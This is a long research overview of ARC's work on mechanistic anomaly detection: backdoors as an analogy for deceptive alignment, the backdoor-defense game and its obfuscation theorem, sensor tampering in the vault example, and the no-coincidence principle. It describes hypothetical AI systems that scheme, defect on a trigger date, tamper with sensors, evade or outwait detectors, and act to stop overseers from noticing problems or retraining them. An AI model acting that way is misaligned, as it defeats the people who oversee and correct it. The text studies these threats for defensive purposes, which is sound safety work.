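ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) gives a partial mathematical treatment of whether a line between normal behaviour and defection has to exist. A backdoor is a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger and much as before on ordinary inputs. ARC compares a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored one, with the training process as the attacker. It calls an input a "defection trigger" if the input contains clues that the model has left training and the model performs very badly on it.

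In the worst case, developers cannot feasibly find a backdoor before they deploy the model, because researchers have shown how to plant one that nobody can efficiently detect, even with full access to the model. A detector that runs during deployment has an advantage because it receives the input that contains the trigger and only has to classify that one input.

Mechanistic anomaly detection still needs a way to distinguish the honest model from the defecting one. ARC studied this as a game. An attacker chooses an original function and a backdoored function that agree on almost all inputs but differ on the trigger. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must work out which pair it received. If the attacker could also choose the trigger, the defender could in general do no better than guess. The attacker could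 take two functions that agree on almost all inputs and choose as the trigger an input on which they differ, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

ARC removed this symmetry by having the trigger chosen at random after the attacker had committed to the original function. The defender can then train several new models on small samples of the suspect model's behaviour and take a vote among their outputs. Because the samples probably miss the inputs where the two functions differ, the new models tend to reproduce the original function. If the vote differs from the suspect model's output, the defender raises an alarm.

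ARC doubted that this defence would work against deceptive alignment. A real defection trigger depends on the model's careful reasoning about its situation, so it is not random. New models trained from scratch could also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. The difference between the honest and the defecting model would have to come from details of the model's reasoning, such as how it judges whether it is still in training, and ARC found this difficult to formalise. The result therefore leaves Matolcsi's question open, because it shows that a defender can win when there is a suitable asymmetry, but not that a schemer's reasoning will provide one.

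The same gap makes backdoors an imperfect test for detectors. As Jenner and colleagues noted, an attacker who poisons the training data trains the model to misbehave, whereas a scheming model would defect without having done so in training. One decent defence against backdoors is to train the model further on trusted data, in the hope that it forgets the trigger. There is no reason to expect this to work against a schemer, which already behaves well on such data.

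### After the alarm

ARC suggested that if the detector flags a betrayal, developers could shut the system down and retrain it on the input that triggered the flag. Xu had the same response in mind, with an inspection first and a penalty in training if the model really had defected, although he called what happens after a flag "a bit confusing".

The alarm has to come before the output takes effect. Filan asked why anyone would check the model's reasoning rather than the result. One answer was that the detector might catch a plan to kill everyone before the model carried it out. Xu added that the result might never be visible. If an AI had hacked every camera and heart monitor, a last survivor with every sensor ever made could not tell whether the rest of humanity was alive. In the vault example, developers can run the detector on each proposed plan and discard any it flags. An agent that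 acts continuously is harder to supervise, because the detector has to keep up with every action that could do serious harm.

Late alarms are acceptable when no single decision matters much. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A flagged mistake is then a useful training example. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) studied detectors that flag suspicious training signals so that people can investigate or discard them. It concluded that current methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

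A takeover attempt is a high-stakes event. Every copy of the day-50 model would defect on the same day, so developers could not learn from the first copy before the others acted. If a thousand copies were running and the detector caught 99 percent of them, it would miss about ten.

ARC also acknowledged that shutting a system down, even briefly, might cause a catastrophe if people depended on it, and that people might be unable to judge the flagged output. Christiano later wrote in *Returning to ARC* that even optimists about monitoring typically expect it to fail at some point, when people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even after someone has pointed it out. They might not be able to tell whether an AI assistant had found a real threat or raised a false alarm.

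Developers would still need to use judgement even if the rate of false alarms were very low. At one false alarm per million uses, a billion uses would produce about a thousand false alarms, and a single real defection would be hidden among them. If each flagged output is one of many proposed plans, developers lose little by rejecting them all, but doing so could be disastrous if some are responses to an emergency.

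Developers who retrain the model to penalise it for attacking on day 50 might get a model that never attacks, but they might also get one that waits until day 70 or attacks only when no detector is running. The new training example would not distinguish between these models. Retraining also changes the weights, so developers would have to check that the old explanation still applied and might need to find a new one.

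Jenner and colleagues listed as an open question whether a model trained against a detector learns to stop tampering or only to evade the detector. Christiano's more recent concern, in *Returning to ARC*, is AI systems that try to avoid penalties. If developers respond to misbehaviour by regaining control and retraining the system, it has an incentive to stop them from noticing the problem or regaining control. He thought it likely that very powerful, widely deployed systems could do this permanently.

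Developers might avoid some of these problems by using the explanation before deployment. For the day-50 model, once training ends, the explanation already includes the lemma that the check always comes out true. A program could look for results that never changed in training and work out what the model would do if they changed. Christiano described a similar use, in which developers who understood mechanistically why a model predicted well in training could work out when its accuracy would deteriorate, for example because it gave true answers only when it classified its input as coming from training. This is harder than raising an alarm on day 50, because the program has to follow branches the model never took on the reference set. A large network could also contain many results that never changed, most of them harmless, like the year.

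## Good behaviour that has a new cause

A useful AI system sometimes has to succeed in a way that nobody has seen before, and the test for an unusual reason may flag that success as readily as it flags tampering. ARC illustrated the problem with three ways the diamond can look safe: nobody tries to steal it, someone tries and a clever defence stops them, or someone steals it and tampers with the sensors. If the reference set contains no attempted robberies, a sub-explanation that leaves out both clever defences and tampering covers the whole set. But it cannot explain why the diamond appears on camera after a successful defence or a successful theft, so the detector gives both a score of 0.

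Matolcsi gave an example of a very strange defence. Nobody used nanobots in the reference set, but a robber later builds a swarm of them to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place before it has left the vault. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any boundary would classify this defence as normal and sensor tampering as anomalous.

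Matolcsi's former colleagues agreed that a detector based only on a set of examples would raise false alarms in cases like this, but they expected such cases to be rarer than he did. He suspected that a slightly different drilling machine would be enough to cause a false alarm, while others thought it would take something more outlandish. He wasn't sure the disagreement meant anything, because there was no algorithm to settle it.

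Filan asked Xu how a detector could tolerate anything new, such as an AI journalist having to report an attempted coup when its first million examples included nothing similar. Xu gave much the same answer as for the model that adds larger numbers than it has seen before. He hoped the detector would raise an alarm if the journalist started making things up, but not if it looked at the footage and described it as usual. Filan then replaced the journalist with an AI that commands the army and has to decide how to respond to the coup, so that the reasoning itself has to change. Xu compared this to a meteor heading for Earth. People would want an AI to do something extraordinary to deflect the meteor, and the detector would have to distinguish doing that from using the distraction to start a rebellion.

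Existing detectors do not try to make this distinction. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* counts out-of-distribution images among the "anomalous mechanisms" that its method can catch. Flagging these images is correct if the aim is to detect unfamiliar processing, but it is a false alarm for anyone who wants the system to handle unfamiliar images. Jenner and colleagues listed the shift between the trusted data and normal new data as one factor that might make detection easier or harder, and wanted researchers to find out how much it matters.

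### Healthy for any reason

Vaniver, a commenter on ARC's post, argued that in the typical important case, people want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. Suppose people want a drug that safely cures a cancer nobody can yet treat. No reference set can include patients cured by the drug, so nobody can check whether it cures them for the normal reason. Vaniver granted that there might still be a normal reason for a patient to be healthy, but doubted that this would help with designing something like a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that collects its energy.

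Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, but can stay healthy for a different reason. Xu described the same aim for the vault, where the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but can be there "for any reason". The diamond stands for people who are alive and well, and the AI should be free to protect them with a new kind of shield or a complicated military campaign.

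One way to allow good behaviour that has a new cause is to narrow what the detector examines. Xu divided the vault system into a policy, a predictor, and a classifier that looks for a diamond in the forecast. If the detector covers only the predictor and the classifier, a new style of planning no longer counts as an anomaly. But developers would have to find these parts inside a trained network or build it in separate parts. They would also need a predictor as good as the one the policy relies on. Xu did not think this approach was particularly plausible.

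Narrowing the detector so that it ignores the AI's planning also leaves part of the problem unsolved. Filan imagined an AI that has always protected the diamond by building walls, until the devil appears and says the AI must beat him at chess to keep it. The narrower detector still has to deal with a forecast in which a chess game keeps the diamond safe. Xu agreed that this was probably a different mechanism.

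The detector therefore has to treat the step from the diamond to the camera differently from everything before it. ARC saw no way to do this with a single sensor, because a camera's reading depends on a chain of causes that includes the defence, the diamond and the light, and nothing about the reading singles out the diamond as the part that matters. Its proposed fix uses a second sensor.

### Two sensors with a common cause

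Suppose the vault has a camera and a scale, and the diamond is present in half the cases in the reference set. Each sensor registers a diamond in half the cases. If the readings were independent, both sensors would register one in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of cases. They do so in 50 percent, because both depend on whether the diamond is there. An explanation has to account for the extra 25 percentage points, and it can do so by including this common cause.

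*Finding gliders in the game of life* (Christiano, 2022) applies the same idea to a much simpler world. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally across it. Two sensors lie on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1 percent of time steps. If they fired independently, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on about 0.0001 percent of time steps. This happens on 0.01 percent of time steps, a hundred times as often, because gliders pass from one sensor to the other.

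In the reference set, gliders form by chance in the starting grid. On a new input, a glider might come from a glider gun, a pattern that keeps emitting them. The original test would flag this input, because the normal explanation includes how the glider formed. Christiano thought this was the right result for detecting anomalies, but not for detecting gliders. He hoped to identify gliders as the "latest" common cause of the two sensor readings. Anything that happened before the glider reached the first sensor, including how it formed, could then vary.

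For the vault, the repaired test has four steps:

1. Find an explanation of why the camera and the scale both register a diamond in the reference set.
2. Consider every sub-explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of this joint behaviour.
3. Keep only those that also account for the camera's reading and the scale's reading on the new input, each taken separately.
4. If any of the remaining sub-explanations fails to account for the two readings occurring together on the new input, flag it.

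The third step lets a new defence through. Suppose the AI builds a wall that stops a robber. Any sub-explanation that accounts for the camera's reading must include the wall, because without the wall the diamond would be gone. It must also include the link from "the diamond is there" to "both sensors register it", since that link produces almost all of the agreement in the reference set. Together, the wall and this link imply that both sensors register a diamond, so the detector does not flag the wall.

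Suppose someone tampers with both sensors. A sub-explanation has to include the tampering with the camera and the scale, but it can omit the step that combines them. In the reference set, the two sensors almost never malfunctioned at the same time, so omitting this step worsens the explanation by less than ε. The sub-explanation then accounts for each reading but not for their agreement, and the detector flags the input.

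A sub-explanation can explain that the camera is on and that the scale is on without explaining that both are on. Xu conceded that this "sounds absurd", but it is possible because a sub-explanation is a list of effects to track, and the list need not include everything that follows logically from them. For example, covariance propagation can track each sensor's average while treating the covariance between the sensors as zero. ARC's suggested sub-explanation keeps the links from the robber's tampering to each sensor and drops the link from the tampering to their covariance.

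A single new input also has no correlation, because a correlation is a pattern across many cases. Xu avoided this problem by treating "both sensors are on" as a single true-or-false output. ARC thought the construction was plausible for simple kinds of explanation, such as cumulant propagation, but did not know whether it would work for others.

### The five levers

Xu illustrated the repair with a predictor whose input is the positions of five levers. A robber is coming, which never happened in training. Switching on levers 1, 2 and 3 builds a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 just switches on the first sensor, and lever 5 just switches on the second. Each lever costs $1, so a search for the cheapest way to make both sensors register a diamond will choose levers 4 and 5, and the robber will take the diamond.

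Of the 32 settings, 11 leave both sensors on, and 7 of those have no wall. Even a search that picked at random among the settings that look good would lose the diamond about 64 percent of the time. The table shows both versions of the test for four of the 11.

| Levers on | Cost | Diamond safe? | Original test | Two-sensor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | $2 | No | Flag | Flag |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | Yes | Flag | Pass |
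| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | $4 | Yes | Flag | Pass |
| All five | $5 | Yes | Flag | Flag |

The original test flags every setting, because neither walls nor tampering occurred in the reference set. As Xu put it, the AI then can't take any actions. With the two-sensor test, the wall is the cheapest setting that passes.

When lever 4 is on as well as the wall, a sub-explanation can attribute the first sensor's reading to the lever. It must still include the wall to explain the second sensor's reading, which means including the agreement too. With all five levers on, a sub-explanation can attribute each reading to its own lever and ignore the wall, so the rule as stated raises a false alarm. Xu said it didn't really matter whether levers 4 and 5 were on too. The false alarm does little harm here, since the wall works without those levers and costs less. A false alarm would matter if a real defence also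 happened to affect the sensors.

### A strawberry on a plate

An anomaly detector should not flag every new cause of good behaviour. In his post on gliders, Christiano applied anomaly detection to a problem posed by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, which is to get a very capable AI to put a strawberry on a plate. Strawberries are usually red and have seeds, a green stem and a particular flavour, and the detector would look for the normal cause of this combination. A strawberry picked by a robot should count as normal, even if people picked all the earlier ones. So should one that reached the plate only because the AI fought a military campaign to protect the convoy delivering it.

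As with the diamond, a perfect atomic replica of a strawberry would not count. Its colour and flavour occur together because a machine copied them, whereas in the reference set they occur together because strawberries grow that way. For a similar reason, the detector would reject a berry from a plant grown from a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome. Christiano at first thought rejecting the replica was a bug, but came to think it was exactly right. If he asked an AI to move him somewhere, he would not want it to kill him and assemble a perfect copy at the destination.

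The verdict can depend on which observations the developers choose to explain. Christiano considered a strawberry that a robot smashes and then carefully reconstructs, and said that whether it counts should be up to us. The nanobot defence is similarly ambiguous. It should pass if the common cause of the sensor readings is that the diamond is on its pedestal, but it fails if the common cause is that nothing has moved the diamond, because the robber's swarm did move it. Vaniver's drug would presumably pass if it dissolved a tumour and left the rest of the patient alone, but a treatment that rebuilt much of the body is harder to judge. Developers still have to find observations whose latest common cause is the thing they care about, even though they do not have to define health or safety in words.

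### Half-finished tampering

Matolcsi described a related idea that people at ARC discussed later, which relies on sensor tampering being fragile. If an AI plans to lock a door to protect the diamond and someone deletes that action, a robber takes the diamond and the cameras all show the same thing, an empty pedestal. If the AI instead plans to tamper with two cameras and someone deletes half of the plan, one camera shows a diamond and the other doesn't.

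Before carrying out a plan, a developer could use the predictor to check what the cameras would show if the AI took only some of the planned actions. They would reject the plan if any subset of the actions produced inconsistent readings. In Xu's example, removing any of levers 1, 2 and 3 leaves no wall and both sensors off. Removing lever 5 from the tampering plan leaves the first sensor on and the second off.

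Tampering that fails in practice may leave the same kind of evidence. Jenner and colleagues' standard version of the detection problem doesn't use real cases of failed tampering, but they noted that developers might have some and would certainly want to use them.

Matolcsi thought the idea was clever but had several objections. His most basic objection was that nobody knows how to do it. Anyone can delete half the sentences in a plan written in English, but an advanced AI might express its plan in an internal code that people cannot read. Developers could still delete parts of the code at random or add noise to the AI's activations. Matolcsi called this a very promising line of research, but he did not see why it needed heuristic arguments. He suspected that ARC had added the idea once it realised that the original test could not handle new situations.

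ARC has defended its priorities in reply, but it has no algorithm to offer. Christiano told Vaniver that he was more confident in the choice of research focus than in this repair, and that researchers probably could not say much about new situations before solving the simpler case. In 2022, ARC had mostly set aside the two-sensor construction until it understood explanations better. Four years later, in *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still referred readers to an old post for the basic intuition.

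Matolcsi also pointed out that the number of possible selections grows exponentially with the number of actions, so a plan with 100 actions has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. This did not worry him much, because he expected some efficient search to work. For instance, if the plan uses one action to tamper with each camera, removing one action at a time would reveal the tampering after at most 100 predictions. That method would fail if the plan tampered with each camera in two separate ways, because after one was removed, the other would still be enough.

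The problem is harder if the AI pays people to tamper with all the cameras, or builds another AI to do it. Deleting the payment from the plan prevents all the tampering, so the cameras still agree. Matolcsi understood ARC's answer to be that the detector should delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation must include a separate statement for each camera that the hired people will tamper with it, and removing one of these statements leaves the rest inconsistent.

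This resembles Xu's reply to Filan that a mechanism has to include how an action worked as well as what the AI wanted, and it has the same weakness. If "they were paid to fool the cameras, and they are good at their job" is an acceptable explanation, there is nothing to split. Matolcsi also did not understand what it would mean to delete other parts of an explanation. An honest defence might rely on gravity being constant, and he had no idea whether the explanation would become incoherent without it. The two-sensor version seems to answer this example, because a sub-explanation without gravity could not account for the scale's readings in the reference set and so would not qualify. Matolcsi acknowledged that the approach of deleting parts of an explanation might have a sensible version he had never managed to understand.

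ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives a partial reply to a similar objection about outside agents. An outside agent must also act deliberately to tamper with the sensors, so a method that detects deliberate tampering might also work on the agent. People could also watch the AI's actions for signs that it was delegating the tampering. ARC thought it would be a mistake to abandon an approach too early because of outside agents, but accepted that it would have to deal with them eventually.

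In Matolcsi's remaining objection, a robber tries to steal the diamond and make the cameras show a fake one, and the AI protects both the diamond and the cameras. If the actions that protect the diamond and half of those that protect the cameras are deleted, the robber takes the diamond, the cameras that are still protected show an empty pedestal, and the others show the fake. The check would therefore reject an entirely honest plan. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

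The two-sensor test may have the same problem. A sub-explanation might leave out the AI's protection of the cameras and attribute each reading to the robber's failed attempt to tamper with them. Nobody has written the rules that would determine whether such a sub-explanation is allowed. The problem is serious because an AI that guards anything valuable will often face opponents who try to hide what they have done.

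### Changes to the sensors themselves

An AI that does its job well may also improve the sensors. Filan imagined two people watching camera feeds and reporting whether humanity is flourishing. The AI might keep them healthy, help them concentrate, or make it easier for them to talk. Their reports would become more accurate and perhaps more correlated, which could look like an anomaly. Filan worried that almost any good thing an AI did, such as making electronics more reliable, might have this effect.

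Xu wasn't sure of the answer. As a baseline, he suggested that the AI only protect people from outside threats, and that people design all better sensors themselves. They could still ask the AI for anything they could identify through their existing observations, such as a strawberry to eat or a supply of iron. He found it much less clear how they could ask for a better camera. If changes came slowly, developers could handle them the same way as the vault's sixth camera.

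Better sensors could also make the detector less necessary. If levers 4 and 5 cost $2 each, tampering would cost $4 and the wall would still cost $3, so the cheapest plan would be the honest one. In its post on distinguishing mechanisms, ARC considers using other AI systems to help make real sensors so numerous and well protected that tampering is harder than the task itself. ARC had two main worries. First, the result depends on what the predictor takes a sensor reading to be. If a reading is just whatever ends up in a data centre's records, a successful robot rebellion could rewrite the records and leave nothing to detect. Second, as the ELK report had already warned, it is dangerous to rely on sensors to hold back AI systems that "want" to tamper, because a shock or a mistaken assumption could upset the balance of physical power.

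A more modest goal is to make sensors that nobody could tamper with by accident. A random search of Xu's levers often results in tampering, but if the sensors were well protected, probably only a system that was aiming to tamper would find a way. Developers would then have to recognise that aim in the system that proposes the plans, which would bring back the question of what the system is trying to do. ARC considered recognising the aim to be the main difficulty.

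Developers might instead keep some sensors secret from the AI and check them only when judging the result. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* warns that a model may learn to predict those readings too, either by detecting the sensors or by inferring their likely locations from people's past behaviour. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* suggests that secret sensors are probably enough to catch tampering by the planner, but not by an outside thief, who may try to block every sensor with a screen that shows a false picture. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief doesn't know about, the false picture will lack it, and a comparison with earlier footage will reveal the theft. This could help against Matolcsi's tampering robber, but it would not stop the check on half-finished plans from rejecting an honest defence.

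### Keeping to familiar situations

If no repair works, developers could still use a detector that flags everything new. ARC thought that an AI under this restriction might do superhuman work and even find solutions no human could understand, as long as the diamond appeared on camera by the same mechanism as before. How much the AI could do would depend on how its reasoning was organised. For example, an AI that had learned to build walls might design a much better wall if its predictor represented all walls in the same way.

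Limiting a detector to familiar situations matters more for sensor tampering than for deceptive alignment. ARC considered it essential that a solution to ELK work in new situations, since people want to know whether the diamond is safe after an unprecedented defence. Flagging anything out of distribution for people to review may be enough to catch a defection. Xu expected a limited detector to handle at least some deceptively aligned models, but he thought the version of ELK it solved would not be very useful. He thought that most likely neither the limited detector nor the full one would work. If the limited one did, he thought the full one probably would too, because there seemed to be many ways to extend it.

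Even for deceptive alignment, people need time to inspect each flagged case. A new cancer drug has to go through long trials anyway, so a flag might add little delay. But an AI that uses nanobots to protect a diamond from a robber has to act before the diamond leaves the vault, so the robber will get away with it if the AI must wait for approval.

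## Whether explanations can be found and mechanisms told apart

Every version of the test assumes that someone has already explained the model's behaviour, and that a program can quickly work out which of two possible mechanisms produced an output. ARC has not shown that either is possible in general. It has treated both as bets and has tried to state them precisely enough for somebody to prove or refute.

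### Two ways to output 1

A circuit that outputs 1 if either of two smaller circuits, A and B, outputs 1 has two clearly distinct mechanisms for producing that output. Checking A and B shows which was responsible. In the comments on ARC's 2022 post, Christiano wrote that in every case he knew of with two clearly distinct mechanisms, an efficient algorithm could tell them apart. He was "extremely interested" in counterexamples.

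The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. It can be zero because both products contain a zero, or because two non-zero products happen to cancel, as in 2 × 6 − 3 × 4. Replacing every non-zero entry with a random number and recalculating shows which is the case. The determinant will still be zero if the matrix's zeros were responsible, but will almost certainly change if the products cancelled. This test also works for large matrices, which have too many products to list.

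Christiano also considered a circuit that computes "A or B" but has been obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that nobody can read how it works. An efficient program can still tell the mechanisms apart by using the secret key to unscramble the circuit and then checking A and B. This program would be hard to find from the scrambled circuit alone, but Christiano's principle requires only that it exist. He was also interested in a stronger version, in which the program is never much longer than the circuit. The obfuscated circuit satisfies this version too, because the secret key is built into it.

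For a detector, it is not enough that such a program exists. Somebody has to find it.

### Numbers that pass for primes

Christiano's hardest example is a test for prime numbers. To test n, pick a smaller number x and check whether

xⁿ = x (mod n)

which means that xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every x, and most other numbers fail for most x. The exceptions are Carmichael numbers, which are not prime but pass every time.

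The smallest composite number that always passes is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. A number n with no repeated prime factor always passes if n − 1 is divisible by p − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16. So 561 passes by coincidence, not because it is close to being prime.

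ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares this to sensor tampering. Suppose people know only this test, and use a computer to search for a large number that passes it and has some further property. If the property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that lead to footage of smiling people may return a plan to tamper with the cameras. If no efficient program can tell tampering plans from plans that lead to real smiling people, the predictor cannot help people detect the tampering.

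A stronger test does catch Carmichael numbers. When n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. Dividing either 2⁵⁶⁰ or 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, which is consistent with 561 being prime. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1 also leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 cannot be prime.

Primality is therefore not a counterexample to the principle, but it is not very reassuring. Mathematicians knew the weaker test for a long time before they found the stronger ones in the 1970s, and nothing about the weaker test shows how to improve it. Gradient descent might likewise find a predictor that depends on some hidden fact when no one has a way to learn how to detect that fact. Christiano said he would become meaningfully more optimistic if someone found an automatic way to strengthen the test, perhaps a short instruction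 to randomise parts of it.

He put the chance at about 20 percent that some formal version of the principle is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Such a principle would apply to every possible circuit and have consequences for number theory and many other fields, so failing to find counterexamples is only weak evidence for it. Counterexamples are also hard to judge because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms". Christiano warned that people might redraw the categories to avoid a case that didn't fit, which is close to Kumar's complaint that the approach is unfalsifiable.

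If the principle is false, mechanistic anomaly detection and many alternatives fail in the worst case. Developers could not train an honest reporter, because gradient descent cannot find an efficient program that does not exist. Interpretability would fail for the same reason. Christiano did not want to excuse the failure by saying that the predictor doesn't "know" about the tampering and so has not hidden anything, since the AI would still be competently disempowering people. He did see a possible way out, because whether a number is prime is something like a raw fact with little internal structure, while a predictor that models people and cameras in mechanical detail may have much more structure for a detector to use. Developers could try to verify that their own predictor has this structure.

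### Defending against a backdoor

The ARC work on backdoors replaces vague talk of mechanisms with a game that has exact rules. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, defined it for functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class.
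2. Chance selects a trigger, x\*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction q of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which. The defender sees the function's full description.

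If the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning that it can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d × q))

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of 0s and 1s. Rules of the form "output 1 if the number is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1, since no such rule outputs 1 for the number 3 and 0 for the number 5. In a class like this, an attacker can hardly change one answer without changing many others. In a richer class, the attacker can change the answer on the trigger alone, and the defender wins reliably only if q is much smaller than 1/d.

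The defence behind this theorem, a vote among newly trained models, generally takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore also considered defenders that must run in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. They proved that if an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, a defender can efficiently protect that class. The reverse is not always true. In a model where functions can consult a shared source of random answers, they constructed a class that no algorithm can efficiently learn but that is easy to defend, because any two of its functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so no valid backdoor exists.

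No efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that circuits can be efficiently obfuscated so that nobody can efficiently distinguish the obfuscated versions of two circuits that behave identically.

In the proof, the attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, and f is a scrambled version of it. The attacker then makes a "punctured" key, which can calculate every output except the one for x\*. The backdoored function f\* is a scrambled program that uses the punctured key on every input except x\*, where it gives the wrong answer, so it differs from f on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. Even someone with the punctured key could not tell whether that answer was right, and the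 scrambling hides that the program treats x\* specially. A defender who holds f\* and the trigger can therefore do essentially no better than guess.

This is compatible with Christiano's principle, because an efficient way to recognise the backdoor exists. A program that contained the original key could calculate the right answer for x\* and compare it with f\*'s output. But the theorem shows that a defender may be unable to find such a method efficiently, even when the defender can read the whole circuit and is examining the input that triggers the backdoor.

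### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reported that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (October 2026) posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Many other hardness results relied on the hypothesis, but the backdoor theorem does not. It concerns only defenders that run in polynomial time, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential but still much slower than polynomial. For example, an algorithm that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would refute the hypothesis, but would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a problem with 1,000 variables. If P equalled NP, there would be no one-way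 functions, but whether P equals NP is still an open question.

The assumption about obfuscation could still hold despite the refutation. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to construct an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions, some of which require problems to stay hard even for attackers who take somewhat longer than polynomial time. A fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT would break these assumptions, but one that merely beats exponential time might not, because translating a cryptographic problem into 3-SAT usually adds many variables, and solving the larger problem could take longer than trying every key. The refutation therefore gives a defender no general way around the theorem.

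### Mechanistic defences

Christiano and colleagues thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce their construction, but found it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense. The theorem also does not rule out defences of simpler classes, and one such defence closely resembles mechanistic anomaly detection.

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input bits and gives its answer at the end of a branch, called a leaf. If every input is equally likely, each question about a new bit splits the inputs that reach it in half, so a leaf that comes after k questions receives 1/2ᵏ of all inputs. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches a leaf after 30 or more questions is therefore at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million.

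If two trees disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. To keep the disagreement below one in 2⁶⁰, at least one of the leaves must come after 30 or more questions. The original tree almost never sends a random trigger that deep, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender only has to run the tree once and count the questions. This check needs no training examples and relies on how the tree produced its answer.

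For other kinds of function, it can be much harder to know where to look. Thomas Read found an example with two logical formulas. One outputs 1 if the last two bits are both 1. The other also outputs 1 if every bit except the last is 1, so with 100 bits the two disagree on only one input out of 2¹⁰⁰, the trigger. Read wrote the second formula so that every step receives every possible pair of values at least one eighth of the time, which defeats the obvious defence of checking each step for unusual pairs. If someone rewrites the formula in the natural way, one part does something extremely rare on the trigger. Whether a mechanism looks unusual can therefore depend on how one writes down the computation, even when its behaviour is the same.

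ARC hopes to avoid obfuscation by watching the network as it trains. In the backdoor construction, a defender who had seen the original key could easily detect the trigger. Similarly, an observer might record each piece of structure as gradient descent adds it to a network, before later training obscures it. ARC's 2026 overview says that mechanistic analysis of finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, and that any detector that has to withstand an adversary probably needs to monitor training.

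### Whether every surprise has a reason

Watching training helps only if there is an explanation to record. ARC bases its belief that there is one on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which holds that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11 percent of the digits of π, mathematicians would expect someone to be able to explain why, even without a proof.

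ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a formal version. It concerns reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. Suppose such a circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs to consider, and each would have a chance of about 1/2ⁿ of giving such an output if the circuit were random. The probability that none of them does is about

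(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

which is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ when n is only 10. Some circuits do have the property for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

The conjecture is that a single efficient program can check explanations of this property. For every circuit that has the property, there is a reasonably short piece of advice that makes the program accept. For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept. If the figure were 100 percent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. Allowing mistakes on 1 percent of random circuits makes the claim much weaker, and also distinguishes an explanation from a proof.

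Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson proposed a version for neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), but were agnostic about whether it is true. ARC has said that if its own version turned out to be false, it might lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction. One awkward case from ordinary mathematics is the Hadamard conjecture, a statement about grids of 1s and −1s that nearly all mathematicians believe. ARC's view implies that the Hadamard conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, recalled that he and his colleagues could not find any simple argument for it.

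### Matching sampling at no more than the cost of training

An explanation that exists may still be too expensive to use. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets a standard for how useful an explanation should be, called the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network with weights θ that takes a context c and an input x. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights an explanation π that is at most a constant factor longer than the weights. For any number of samples N, three conditions should then hold:

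- G takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network N times.
- On average over random contexts, its squared error is no worse than that of N random samples:

  E_c[(G(θ, π, c, N) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ (1/N) × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

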